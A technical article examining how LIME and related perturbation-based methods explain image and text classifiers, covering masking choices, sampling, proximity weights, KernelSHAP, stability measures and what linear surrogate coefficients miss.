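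A transformer receives all tokens at once, with their positions, and computes each token's representation from others in the text. Deleting a word moves all later tokens forward. Replacing it with UNKWORDZ keeps a placeholder, but most transformers have no single token for that string, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, none of which indicates that a word is missing. A mask token does indicate this to models such as BERT, which learned to predict masked words from their context. But their training masked only a small share of the tokens, whereas LIME removes about half the words on average, and most classifiers built on such models are trained for their actual task without mask tokens. A word can also be blanked by making the network ignore its position, but this requires more access than the text box of a commercial service provides.

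No option is neutral for all three types, and explanations produced with different options are hard to compare. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when researchers test an explanation by removing the highest-ranked tokens, the results also depend on whether they mask or replace those tokens.

### Fluent text with the opposite meaning

A frequent complaint about deletion is that it produces broken text. The subtitle of *LIME-LLM* (2026), which has a language model fill the gaps instead, promises "Fluent Counterfactuals, Not Broken Text". However, whether a perturbed text looks real and whether it keeps its meaning are two separate matters:

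| Original | After deletion | Fluent? | Same judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a really good film | a good film | yes | yes |
| the film is not bad | the film is bad | yes | no |
| the film is good | film good | no | yes |
| the film is not bad | the is not | no | no |

"The film is bad" is an ordinary review. A sentiment classifier has probably learned from many texts like it, so its output for this sentence is good evidence of how it behaves in use. A correct classifier should also give "positive" a much lower probability here than for the original text, and the resulting coefficient for "not" is informative. The change of meaning is a problem only if we assume that all perturbed inputs deserve the same label as the original.

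Any reader understands a text with words removed, such as "Film good", but it may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the output could drop because of the missing grammar rather than the missing words. If a language model fills the gaps, the text may be fluent but reverse the meaning, for example by changing "not bad" to "really bad".

### Keeping related words together

Removing words in groups avoids some of the broken texts. *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (Shi, Du and Fan, 2020) uses Stanford CoreNLP, a set of language-analysis programs that includes a parser, to find words that depend on each other. Its method, LEDSNA, keeps or removes these words together. In a sentence about Lincoln Park in Seattle, for example, it would remove "Lincoln" only together with "Park".

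If words are always removed together, an explanation cannot separate their effects, just as it cannot separate the effects of an ear and some snow in the same image patch. Treating "not bad" as a single unit would prevent it from being reduced to "bad", but the explanation would then not show whether the classifier used the word "not".

Shi and colleagues compared LEDSNA with LIME on 1,000 Chinese reviews, using SnowNLP, a Chinese sentiment-analysis tool, as the classifier. LEDSNA had the higher $R^2$ on 98.4% of the reviews. In the six examples they list, LIME's $R^2$ is between 0.44 and 0.59 and LEDSNA's is between 0.87 and 0.997.

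These figures are weak evidence about the grouping, because LEDSNA also replaces the linear surrogate with support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel, and Shi and colleagues did not test either change alone. This surrogate can follow strongly curved relationships, so it may fit better with any features. It also has no single coefficient per word, so it is unclear how Shi and colleagues obtained each word's importance. For this experiment they mention only the Stanford Word Segmenter, which finds the boundaries between words in Chinese text, where there are no spaces. Some of the grouping may therefore have been ordinary word division rather than grouping by grammar.

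### From paragraphs down to words

Long texts have too many words to explain all at once. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that starts with large units and divides only the important ones. The units can be paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. To find phrases, MExGen uses the language software spaCy to produce a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The algorithm cuts the tree into branches until no phrase exceeds a maximum length, then recombines some very short phrases.

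Splitting only the most important sentences into words reduces the number of queries. MExGen's variant of LIME uses a fixed number of perturbed inputs per unit, for example 10, so an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each would need 6,000 queries if every word were a unit. Starting with whole sentences takes 300 queries. The software can then split the three most important sentences into words and leave the other 27 whole, which gives 87 units and 870 further queries, or 1,170 in total.

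The algorithm can miss an important word in a sentence that looks unimportant. In "the plot is brilliant but the ending is terrible", the two judgements may cancel, so removing the sentence would hardly change the output. The algorithm would then not split the sentence, and neither "brilliant" nor "terrible" would get a coefficient. MExGen can reduce this risk by letting users choose some of the sentences to split.

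Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed the framework for models that write text, and they tested it on summaries and answers to questions. It also applies to classifiers, because one of the scores they use is the log probability of the original output, which is the log probability of the class when the output is a single label. They removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the score changed. The LIME variant beat PartitionSHAP, a method that gives all tokens in a cluster the same attribution score, in all five combinations of model and dataset, by margins of about 3% to nearly 40%. Removing one unit at a time, with one query per unit, also beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five.

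In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners showed no significant preference between explanations with sentences only and explanations with several levels. The extra detail may still help someone looking for a fault in the model.

In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to much longer texts. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes/no questions about contracts and scientific papers. One contract has 6,000 words, so a linear surrogate fitted to 1,000 perturbed inputs has more coefficients than outputs, and many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. LIME's ranking of the words was useless, because removing the 100 highest-ranked words did not lower the probability of the answer.

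Focus-LIME first uses a smaller model to select paragraphs, then sentences within them. The large model then receives copies of the document with words removed only from the selected passages. For GPT-4o, removing the top 100 words now lowered the probability by 0.75 on contracts and 0.41 on papers. If only 100 words can be removed, each with an even chance, the average copy lacks just 50 of the 6,000 words, although the passages that matter most may still be missing many of theirs.

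The explanations also covered most of the text that legal experts had marked as evidence. They included 65% of the marked passage when they highlighted 1.5 times as many words as it contained, and 91% when they highlighted twice as many. There is no corresponding figure for plain LIME, so the gain from Focus-LIME on this measure is unknown.

### Language models as classifiers

A general language model can serve as a classifier when a prompt asks it to choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Researchers call this zero-shot classification if the prompt includes no solved examples. The output $f(x_z)$ is then the probability of one of these answers, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since every perturbed input requires another query to a large model.

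*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one. The study used 12 language models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion. The models classified 2,210 film-review sentences as positive or negative without being given examples. Each explanation used LIME or Kernel SHAP with tokens as the units and 1,000 perturbed inputs, so explaining every sentence for one model with one method took 2.21 million queries.

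They estimate that 50 explanations for GPT-4o, or 50,000 queries, cost over $100. At the input price they give, $2.50 per million tokens, this corresponds to up to 800 tokens per query. A prompt that long could include several solved examples, and a single review sentence would cost much less.

Their alternative fits the surrogate to the outputs of a cheap model. They first test on up to 50 inputs whether the resulting explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the expensive model. They then use the cheap model only for inputs that both models put in the same class. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o on the review sentences, costs fell by a factor of 8.7 on average and by up to 14 if the cheap model ran on local hardware. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, the factors were 3.4 and 5.6. They report more than 90% of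 the original fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

The 90% figure is less informative than it sounds, because a cheap model has to reach 90% to pass the test. The test also measures only average fidelity. If GPT-4o relied on a peculiar cue in a few texts, as the newsgroup classifier did on "Posting", a cheap model that didn't use the cue could still pass the test and agree on the label, but its explanation would miss the cue. The method is therefore better suited to routine uses such as shortening prompts than to finding unexpected faults.

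A prompt contains instructions as well as the text to be classified. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) treated the tokens of both as features when explaining five open models on eight datasets. Removing part of an instruction changes the task, so a high coefficient for a word like "sentiment" may only mean that the model needs the instruction to perform the task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users exclude such fixed parts of a prompt.

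Tropeano and colleagues mainly studied the effect of removing layers from the models, which often left accuracy intact but changed how well the explanations identified influential tokens. Even before they removed any layers, zero-shot Llama-2 correctly classified only 49.4% of the film-review sentences in SST-2, which has two classes. An accurate explanation of a zero-shot classifier may therefore describe a model that does no better than guessing.

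Some services return only the chosen answer, so the surrogate has to fit zeros and ones. If the answer stays "positive" on all 1,000 copies, every coefficient is zero. The answer may also vary between identical queries because language models often pick their words at random. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that this variation can invalidate some of the guarantees of Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. Averaging several answers to each perturbed input reduces the variation but multiplies the number of queries.

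*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the default number of queries per prediction at 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Their method avoids these extra queries by fitting one model to the classifier's existing predictions for a whole dataset. They compared the three methods on RoBERTa, a smaller language model that others had trained to predict the outcome of court appeals. They checked whether each method ranked the passages marked by human annotators above the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. LIME's low score could mean that its coefficients are noisy on long judgments. But the classifier may also rely on passages that the annotators considered irrelevant, in which case an accurate explanation would score badly too.

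## Which altered inputs are drawn, and how local they are

LIME can try only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbed copies of an image or a long text. It draws them differently for images and texts, and only the text method produces many copies close to the original.

### Coin flips and random counts

For an image, the software removes each patch independently with probability 1/2 (Garreau and Mardaoui). For a text with $d$ distinct words, it draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and then removes $s$ of those words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau analyse this version). By default it draws 1,000 altered copies of an image and 5,000 of a text.

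In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use only one rule, which is to draw parts of the input at random and to draw the number of parts uniformly. The text software follows this rule, but the image software does not.

For an image with 72 patches, LIME's random copies lack 36 patches on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{72}/2 \approx 4.2$. About 95% of the copies lack between 28 and 44 patches. Only about one copy in 80,000 lacks 18 or fewer, a quarter of the image. Even the closest of 1,000 copies usually lacks about 23. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), which proposes a modified version of LIME, measures the distance in pixel values instead. On ImageNet photographs, LIME's copies were typically about 70% as far from the original as an all-zero image.

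In a text of 20 distinct words, a quarter of the 5,000 copies are missing five words or fewer, and about 250 are missing exactly one. Another quarter are missing 16 words or more, so the text rule also produces more nearly empty copies than coin flips would.

Other libraries use the name LIME for different sampling rules. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, draws 100 copies of a text by default and removes each word from a copy with probability 0.5. For the 20-word text, about two of the 100 copies would be missing five words or fewer, compared with 25 under the original rule.

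### The proximity weight

To weight the copies, LIME by default measures how far the binary vector $z$ is from the vector of all ones by the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If $s$ of $d$ features are missing, this distance is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, and the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. The weight depends only on the share of features that are missing:

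| Share removed | Weight |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| a quarter | 0.87 |
| half | 0.50 |
| three quarters | 0.14 |
| all | 0.0003 |

For the image with 72 patches, about 95% of the copies get a weight between 0.32 and 0.68. Weighting therefore hardly changes what the surrogate fits, lowering the average number of missing patches only from 36 to about 35. For the 20-word text, weighting lowers the average number of missing words from 10.5 to 6.2, and about half of the total weight goes to copies missing five words or fewer.

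Weighting makes the text explanation more local because the sample includes copies close to the original, whereas the image sample has almost none. Narrowing the bandwidth would not help much. With $\nu = 0.05$, a copy that lacks 23 patches weighs about 60,000 times as much as one that lacks 36, so 72 coefficients would have to be estimated from a handful of copies.

The scale of the bandwidth also varies between programs. LIME's text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to $\nu = 0.25$. DIANNA's *lime_image* also uses a default width of 25 for images and, according to DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, passes it unchanged to LIME's image code, which doesn't multiply the distance. All weights then lie between 0.999 and 1. A user would probably not notice, because even the intended weights have little effect for images. DEEL-AI's library Xplique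 uses Euclidean distance and a width of 45, and DEEL-AI warns in the documentation that a width unsuited to the size of the input can push all weights close to 0.

The cosine distance treats all patches alike, so a copy without a plain piece of sky is as far from the original as a copy without a face, even if the sky looks the same after the replacement. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) replaced the cosine distance with two measures of how different two images look to people. They explained predictions for 70 photographs and for blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted versions that the network placed in the same top two classes. The squared differences between the explanations for a photograph and its distorted version, summed over all pixels, averaged 1,181 with the cosine distance and 739 and 756 with the perceptual measures.

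The standard deviations were almost as large as the averages or larger. The sum also depends on the size of the coefficients. If the perceptual measures gave most copies very small weights, ridge regression would shrink all the coefficients, and the difference would fall even if the patches were not ranked more consistently.

### A coefficient that changes sign

The bandwidth can decide whether a word counts for or against a class. Suppose that a sentiment classifier returns these probabilities of "positive" for the text "not bad" and its three perturbed copies: 0.7 for "not bad", 0.5 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.4 for the empty text. "Bad" adds 0.2 if "not" is present and subtracts 0.3 if it is absent. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "bad", which has to average the two effects. If each of the four texts occurs once in the sample, the result depends on $\nu$ as follows:

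| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Coefficient of "bad" |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.02 |
| no weighting | −0.05 |

With a narrow bandwidth, the coefficient describes the effect of "bad" in the review as written, while with a wide one it also reflects the word's effect when "not" is removed. Both coefficients are calculated correctly, but a user who sees only one cannot tell that the other has the opposite sign.

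Mardaoui and Garreau found such a change in a real explanation. The coefficient of the word "came" was negative at $\nu \approx 0.1$ and positive above 0.2, so the default of 0.25 is only slightly above the values where the sign changes. Garreau and Mardaoui report the same kind of change for one patch of a photograph classified by InceptionV3, using ten runs at each bandwidth. That patch had a small coefficient, and small coefficients change sign most easily. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose $\nu$.

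### KernelSHAP and the nearly empty input

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME with a different weight. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) to replace LIME's weight, which they considered a heuristic choice. A binary vector that keeps $k$ of $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)},$$

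where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of vectors that keep exactly $k$ features. This choice makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when all features are added one at a time in a random order. In some of these orders the feature comes first or second, so its effect on a nearly empty input counts too.

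For $d = 4$ the weights are as follows, with LIME's default weights for comparison:

| Features kept | Number of vectors | KernelSHAP weight of each | LIME weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.0003 |

KernelSHAP is local only in the sense that it explains one prediction. When there are four features, it gives an input with one feature left the same weight as an input with one feature missing, and twice the weight of an input with half its features. LIME gives the input with one feature missing about six times the weight of the input with one feature left.

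The formula divides by zero for the original and for the empty input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, treats the infinite weights as a requirement that the surrogate match the classifier's output exactly on both. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that software can approximate this with a large constant such as $10^6$. The completely blank image, which LIME almost ignores, therefore fixes the surrogate's constant $w_0$ in KernelSHAP, and so also the sum of the coefficients. If the classifier returns 0.3 for the blank grey image and 0.8 for the photograph, the patches' coefficients must sum to 0.5.

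*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that KernelSHAP can be written as coin-flip sampling with different weights. This is mathematically correct but useless in practice for an image with 72 patches, because coin flips would almost never produce the copies with the largest weights. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, instead draws vectors in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights and always includes the empty and full vectors. For 72 patches, about 39% of the random draws would then be the near copies that LIME lacks, with 18 patches or fewer missing. Another 39% would be nearly blank, with 18 patches or fewer kept.

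KernelSHAP and LIME can therefore explain the same prediction differently, even when they use the same patches and replacement colour and unlimited queries. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, found that the two weights divide non-linear effects among the features in substantially different ways.

### How many copies are enough

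Sampling also makes LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, as they did on the scanned documents. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this source of uncertainty. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical but doesn't remove the random error in the coefficients.

The proximity weights limit the influence of distant copies, but they don't reduce the random variation between runs. Very uneven weights increase it, because the explanation then depends mostly on a few copies. Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless call their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of these weights.

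Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of copies $n$ grows. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, and without the ridge penalty, the distance between the coefficients and their limits stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{2^{21}\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

With 72 patches, $\nu = 0.25$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about $10^{50}$. The image has only $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ different copies, so trying them all would take far fewer queries and give the limits exactly.

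Most of this number comes from $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default bandwidth. The proof bounds the weights from below by the weight of a completely blank image, 0.0003, although a typical copy has a weight of 0.5. For texts, the bound of Mardaoui and Garreau grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$ and is even larger. Both pairs of results establish that a limit exists, so LIME can be studied by calculating that limit. A user can't determine from these results whether 1,000 copies are enough for a particular photograph.

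Repeating a LIME explanation shows how much it varies between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of this stability. The Variables Stability Index applies when each run selects a fixed number of features. It is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If three runs select the words {plot, music, acting}, {plot, music, not} and {plot, music, acting}, the shares for the three pairs are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and the index is 78%. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether a feature has the same coefficient in different runs.

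Each index can be misleadingly high. The first is always 100% if every run keeps all the features, even when their ranking changes completely. The second can be high because the estimates are poor, since wide confidence intervals overlap easily. Visani and colleagues developed the indices for tables of credit data, where LIME draws numbers from a normal distribution, but the calculation also works for words and patches.

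Stability alone is not enough, because a procedure that gives every patch a coefficient of zero is perfectly stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore adjusts the bandwidth to find the most stable explanation that still fits the classifier's outputs well, as measured by $R^2$. A wider bandwidth usually makes explanations more stable but less local.

### Drawing near copies directly

GLIME replaces weighting with a different way of sampling. Tan and colleagues start from the weight $e^{-s/\sigma^2}$, which uses the Euclidean distance between binary vectors. This weight is a product with one factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for each missing patch. The same surrogate therefore results, in the limit, from giving all copies equal weight and flipping a biased coin that removes each patch with probability

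$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}.$$

(The strength of the ridge penalty has to be rescaled to match.) No queries go to copies that hardly count.

Tan and colleagues report that LIME with $\sigma = 0.25$ was very unstable on ImageNet photographs. They compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from different runs by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. The index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered copies, and $R^2$ was close to zero.

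Tan and colleagues describe a width of 0.25 as the default, which is misleading. The software's default is 0.25, but that default is meant for the cosine distance, and they switched to the Euclidean distance, which the 2016 paper recommends for images. In their formula, a copy that lacks a single patch has a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. With the cosine distance, a copy that lacks half its patches has a weight of 0.50, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%.

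The results for GLIME with the biased coin are more useful. The second column below is calculated from the formula, and the other two give the average Jaccard index.

| $\sigma$ | Chance of removing a patch | Agreement, 128 copies | Agreement, 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

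The nearly perfect agreement in the first row is probably worthless, because if the copies followed the formula, almost all of them were the unaltered photograph, which contains no information about the effect of removing patches. The last row is the closest to LIME's defaults for images, because each patch is about as likely to be removed as kept and all copies have equal weight. An index of 0.661 means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 patches. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an image of 60 patches loses about one patch per copy, and two runs share about 17 of their top 20. So copies much closer to the original gave slightly more stable rankings here.

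Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME converges exponentially faster than LIME. They base this partly on two bounds on the number of copies, $d^9 2^{8d} e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME and $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME, leaving out the factors for accuracy. But these bounds only give numbers of copies that are certain to be enough, so comparing them does not show how many each method needs. In their experiments, GLIME did need far fewer copies than LIME when $\sigma$ was small. With LIME's default weights on images, GLIME's sampling would make almost no difference, because the copies would lack about 35 patches instead of 36. To get a local explanation, the user has to choose a narrower neighbourhood as well as a better way to sample it.

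Removing each patch with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5 narrows the neighbourhood, so a copy of the 72-patch image lacks 3.6 patches on average instead of 36. But each patch is then missing from only one copy in 20, and estimating the coefficients with the same precision takes about five times as many copies, unless the surrogate fits better near the original.

Explanations based on local copies can also miss evidence that occurs more than once. In the earlier example of a classifier that responds to "good" anywhere in a text, each of the three occurrences had a coefficient of 0.2 when words were removed with probability 0.5. With a removal probability of 0.05, only one copy in 400 lacks both of the other occurrences, and the coefficient falls to 0.002. An explanation based on nearly complete texts would therefore show that "good" hardly matters, even though the classifier depends on nothing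 else.

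## What the coefficients mean and what a linear surrogate misses

With the same classifier, the word "good" had a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.002, depending only on how many words were missing from the copies. A coefficient can therefore be interpreted only with reference to its neighbourhood. For LIME's image sampling, a short formula gives the coefficient's meaning and can be used to work out what a surrogate misses when it adds up separate contributions.

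### The formula for one patch

Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each patch stays, that all perturbed inputs have equal weight, and that there are enough of them for random error to vanish. This is the limit of a very large bandwidth, and LIME's default weights for images come fairly close to it. Because the coin tosses are independent, the least-squares coefficient of patch $j$ is its covariance with the classifier's output, divided by its variance:

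$$w_j = \frac{E[z_j f] - E[z_j]\,E[f]}{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)}.$$

Here $E$ stands for the average over all perturbed inputs. Half of them keep patch $j$, so $E[z_j] = 1/2$, the variance is $1/4$, and $E[z_j f]$ is half the average output with the patch kept, which is written $E[f \mid z_j = 1]$. Putting these in gives the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive as a limit of their general result:

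$$w_j = 2\,\bigl(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\bigr).$$

The overall average lies halfway between the classifier's average output with the patch and its average output without it, so the coefficient is the difference between those two averages, as it was for woven cloth. If the classifier returns 0.6 on average with the patch and 0.2 without it, the coefficient is 0.4.

A coefficient of 0.4 for a patch is the patch's average effect on the probability across copies of the photograph, most of which lack about half of the other patches. The intact photograph is only one of the $2^d$ images in that average. Covering the patch in the photograph may therefore not lower the probability by 0.4, although a user who sees the coefficient will probably conclude that it would. The effect on the photograph itself can be measured with two queries, one on the intact photograph and one with only that patch covered.

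### Explanations add when classifiers add

Averages add, so if $f = f_1 + f_2$, each coefficient for $f$ is the sum of the coefficients for $f_1$ and $f_2$. This is true at any bandwidth. Weighted least squares has the solution

$$w = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the binary vectors (with an extra 1 for the constant), $W$ holds the weights and $y$ the classifier's outputs. The classifier enters only through $y$, and doubling or adding outputs doubles or adds coefficients. Ridge regression has the same property. If each run draws fresh vectors, the sum is correct up to random error, as Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed with two random forests. Selecting $K$ features first breaks the rule, because the selection can differ from one classifier to the next.

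This property makes it possible to compute the explanation of a random forest from its individual trees. Its drawback is that a patch's coefficients must sum to zero across all classes, because the class probabilities sum to 1 on every copy and a constant output has coefficients of zero. If the fretboard has a positive coefficient for "electric guitar", it must have a negative one for at least one other class, even if a fretboard isn't evidence against that class.

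Many networks add up evidence internally and then convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A linear surrogate does not capture that last step. When one piece of evidence already brings the probability near 1, a second piece adds almost nothing.

### Two detectors with the same explanation

With black replacement, the shape detector described earlier returns 1 only if all $p$ patches that contain part of the shape are present. Over all copies this happens with a chance of $1/2^p$, and among the copies that keep one of these patches it happens with a chance of $1/2^{p-1}$. The coefficient given earlier follows directly:

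$$w_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}} = 2^{1-p}.$$

All other patches get a coefficient of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui give the value as $1/2^p$ in their text, which must be a slip for $2^{1-p}$, the value that follows from the limits in their appendix. For $p = 1$, $1/2^p$ would be 1/2, but they show that the coefficient is exactly 1 when the whole shape lies in one patch.

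Now take a classifier that returns 1 if any one of the $p$ patches is present. The average output is $1 - 1/2^p$, and with patch $j$ kept it is 1. So

$$w_j = 2\left(1 - 1 + \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = 2^{1-p},$$

the same as before. The surrogates differ only in the intercept $w_0$, which is $(1-p)/2^p$ when all patches are necessary and $1 - (p+1)/2^p$ when one is enough. With two patches, both coefficients are 0.5 in either case:

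| Patches kept | Both needed: classifier | Surrogate | Either suffices: classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| one | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A user sees two highlighted patches and no intercept, so the explanations of the two classifiers look identical. Yet covering one patch in the original image changes the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. KernelSHAP also gives both patches 0.5 in both cases. A much narrower neighbourhood would distinguish the classifiers. Removing each patch with probability 5% gives coefficients of 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

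### Local fidelity as R squared

The surrogate in the table is off by 0.25 on every row. The usual summary of such errors is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - \bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. The numerator measures what the surrogate gets wrong, and the denominator what a constant guess would get wrong. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no improvement on the constant.

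For two patches, the average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the outputs is 3/16, so $R^2$ is 2/3 whether both patches are necessary or either is enough. For $p$ patches it is $p/(2^p - 1)$ in both cases, which is 0.43 for three patches and 0.27 for four. The user can thus take a low $R^2$ as a sign that contributions don't add up, but can't tell from it how they combine.

$R^2$ measures the surrogate's error relative to how much the outputs vary. In the earlier example of a classifier that recognises woven cloth from any of 10 patches, the output is 1 on all but one of the 1,024 possible copies, so $R^2$ is about 0.01 even though the surrogate's typical error is only 0.03. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) compute $R^2$ on 10,000 fresh random vectors so that a surrogate does not score well merely because it has many coefficients. On fresh vectors, $R^2$ can fall below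 zero, meaning the constant guess would have been better. Whether a high $R^2$ makes the explanation correct is a separate question.

### A negation that averages out

The review "not bad" served earlier to show how the bandwidth can change a sign. With other invented probabilities, a word can vanish from the explanation altogether. Let the classifier return these probabilities of "positive", with equal weight for all four texts:

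| Text | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The average output is 0.6 with "not" and 0.3 without it, so "not" has a coefficient of 0.3. With "bad" the average is $(0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45$, and without it $(0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45$, so its coefficient is 0. The user would conclude that "not" raises the classifier's output and "bad" has no effect.

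In fact, "bad" raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. The difference between these effects is the interaction of the two words:

$$0.8 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8.$$

The interaction between words is larger than the effect of any single word, and the linear surrogate has no term for it. The surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.36. More queries would not improve the fit, because the surrogate was already fitted to every possible perturbed text.

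### Linear classifiers and average colour

If the classifier itself is linear in the pixels, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, nothing is lost in the fit. Inserting the perturbed input with replacement values $r_u$ gives

$$f(x_z) = \sum_u \lambda_u r_u + \sum_j z_j \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u).$$

This is already linear in $z$, so the surrogate reproduces it exactly at every bandwidth, and the coefficient of patch $j$ is

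$$w_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u).$$

The classifier's weights contribute to a patch's coefficient only in proportion to how much the pixels differ from their replacements. Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate this with a handwritten digit, using black as the replacement color. One patch lay where the classifier had large weights, but its coefficient was zero because the patch was already black.

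LIME's default fill, the patch's mean colour, has a worse effect. If the classifier gives every pixel of the patch the same weight $\lambda$, the sum becomes $\lambda \sum_u (x_u - r_u)$. Differences from a mean add up to zero, so the coefficient is zero however large $\lambda$ is. For example, if a patch has three pixels with brightness 4, 6 and 8, the fill sets all three to 6. A classifier that returns a tenth of the average brightness gives 0.6 before and after the fill, so the patch's coefficient is 0. If the classifier instead returns a tenth of the difference between the last pixel and the first, its output falls from 0.4 to 0, and the coefficient is 0.4.

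| Classifier responds to | Original output | Coefficient, black fill | Coefficient, mean fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| average brightness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| difference in brightness | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the default fill, the first classifier seems to ignore the patch, although the patch is all it uses. Somebody who inspected the copies would see nothing wrong, because the fill removes all the detail in the patch and so visibly changes the image. A plain patch of sky, by contrast, looks the same after the replacement.

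Any classifier, linear or not, that responds only to the average colours of the patches returns the same output on all $2^d$ copies, so every coefficient is zero. $R^2$ can't reveal the problem because it is undefined when the output doesn't vary (zero divided by zero). A confident prediction with no important patches should at least make the user suspicious. But if a classifier for skin lesions relied mostly on how dark the lesion is and a little on its texture, the explanation would reflect only the texture and look normal.

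### Comparison with integrated gradients

To extend the formula for linear classifiers to a neural network, we can replace the network with a linear approximation and use that approximation's weights. A pixel's weight could be its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's value, but a single gradient is unreliable because it can be almost zero when the network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore average the gradient along a straight path on which the photograph gradually fades into its replacement image. Multiplying each pixel's average gradient by $x_u - r_u$ and summing over a patch gives the patch's approximate coefficient. The product for each pixel is its integrated gradient, which is also used as an explanation by itself. This approximation takes about 20 gradient calculations, compared with LIME's 1,000 queries, but requires access to the network's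 internals.

The comparison used the five patches with the largest positive coefficients under each method, for 1,000 images per network. The Jaccard index is 1 if the lists contain the same five patches.

| Images | Network | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | one hidden layer | 0.99 |
| | VGG-type, 4 layers | 0.81 |
| | VGG-type, 8 layers | 0.75 |
| | VGG-type, 12 layers | 0.71 |
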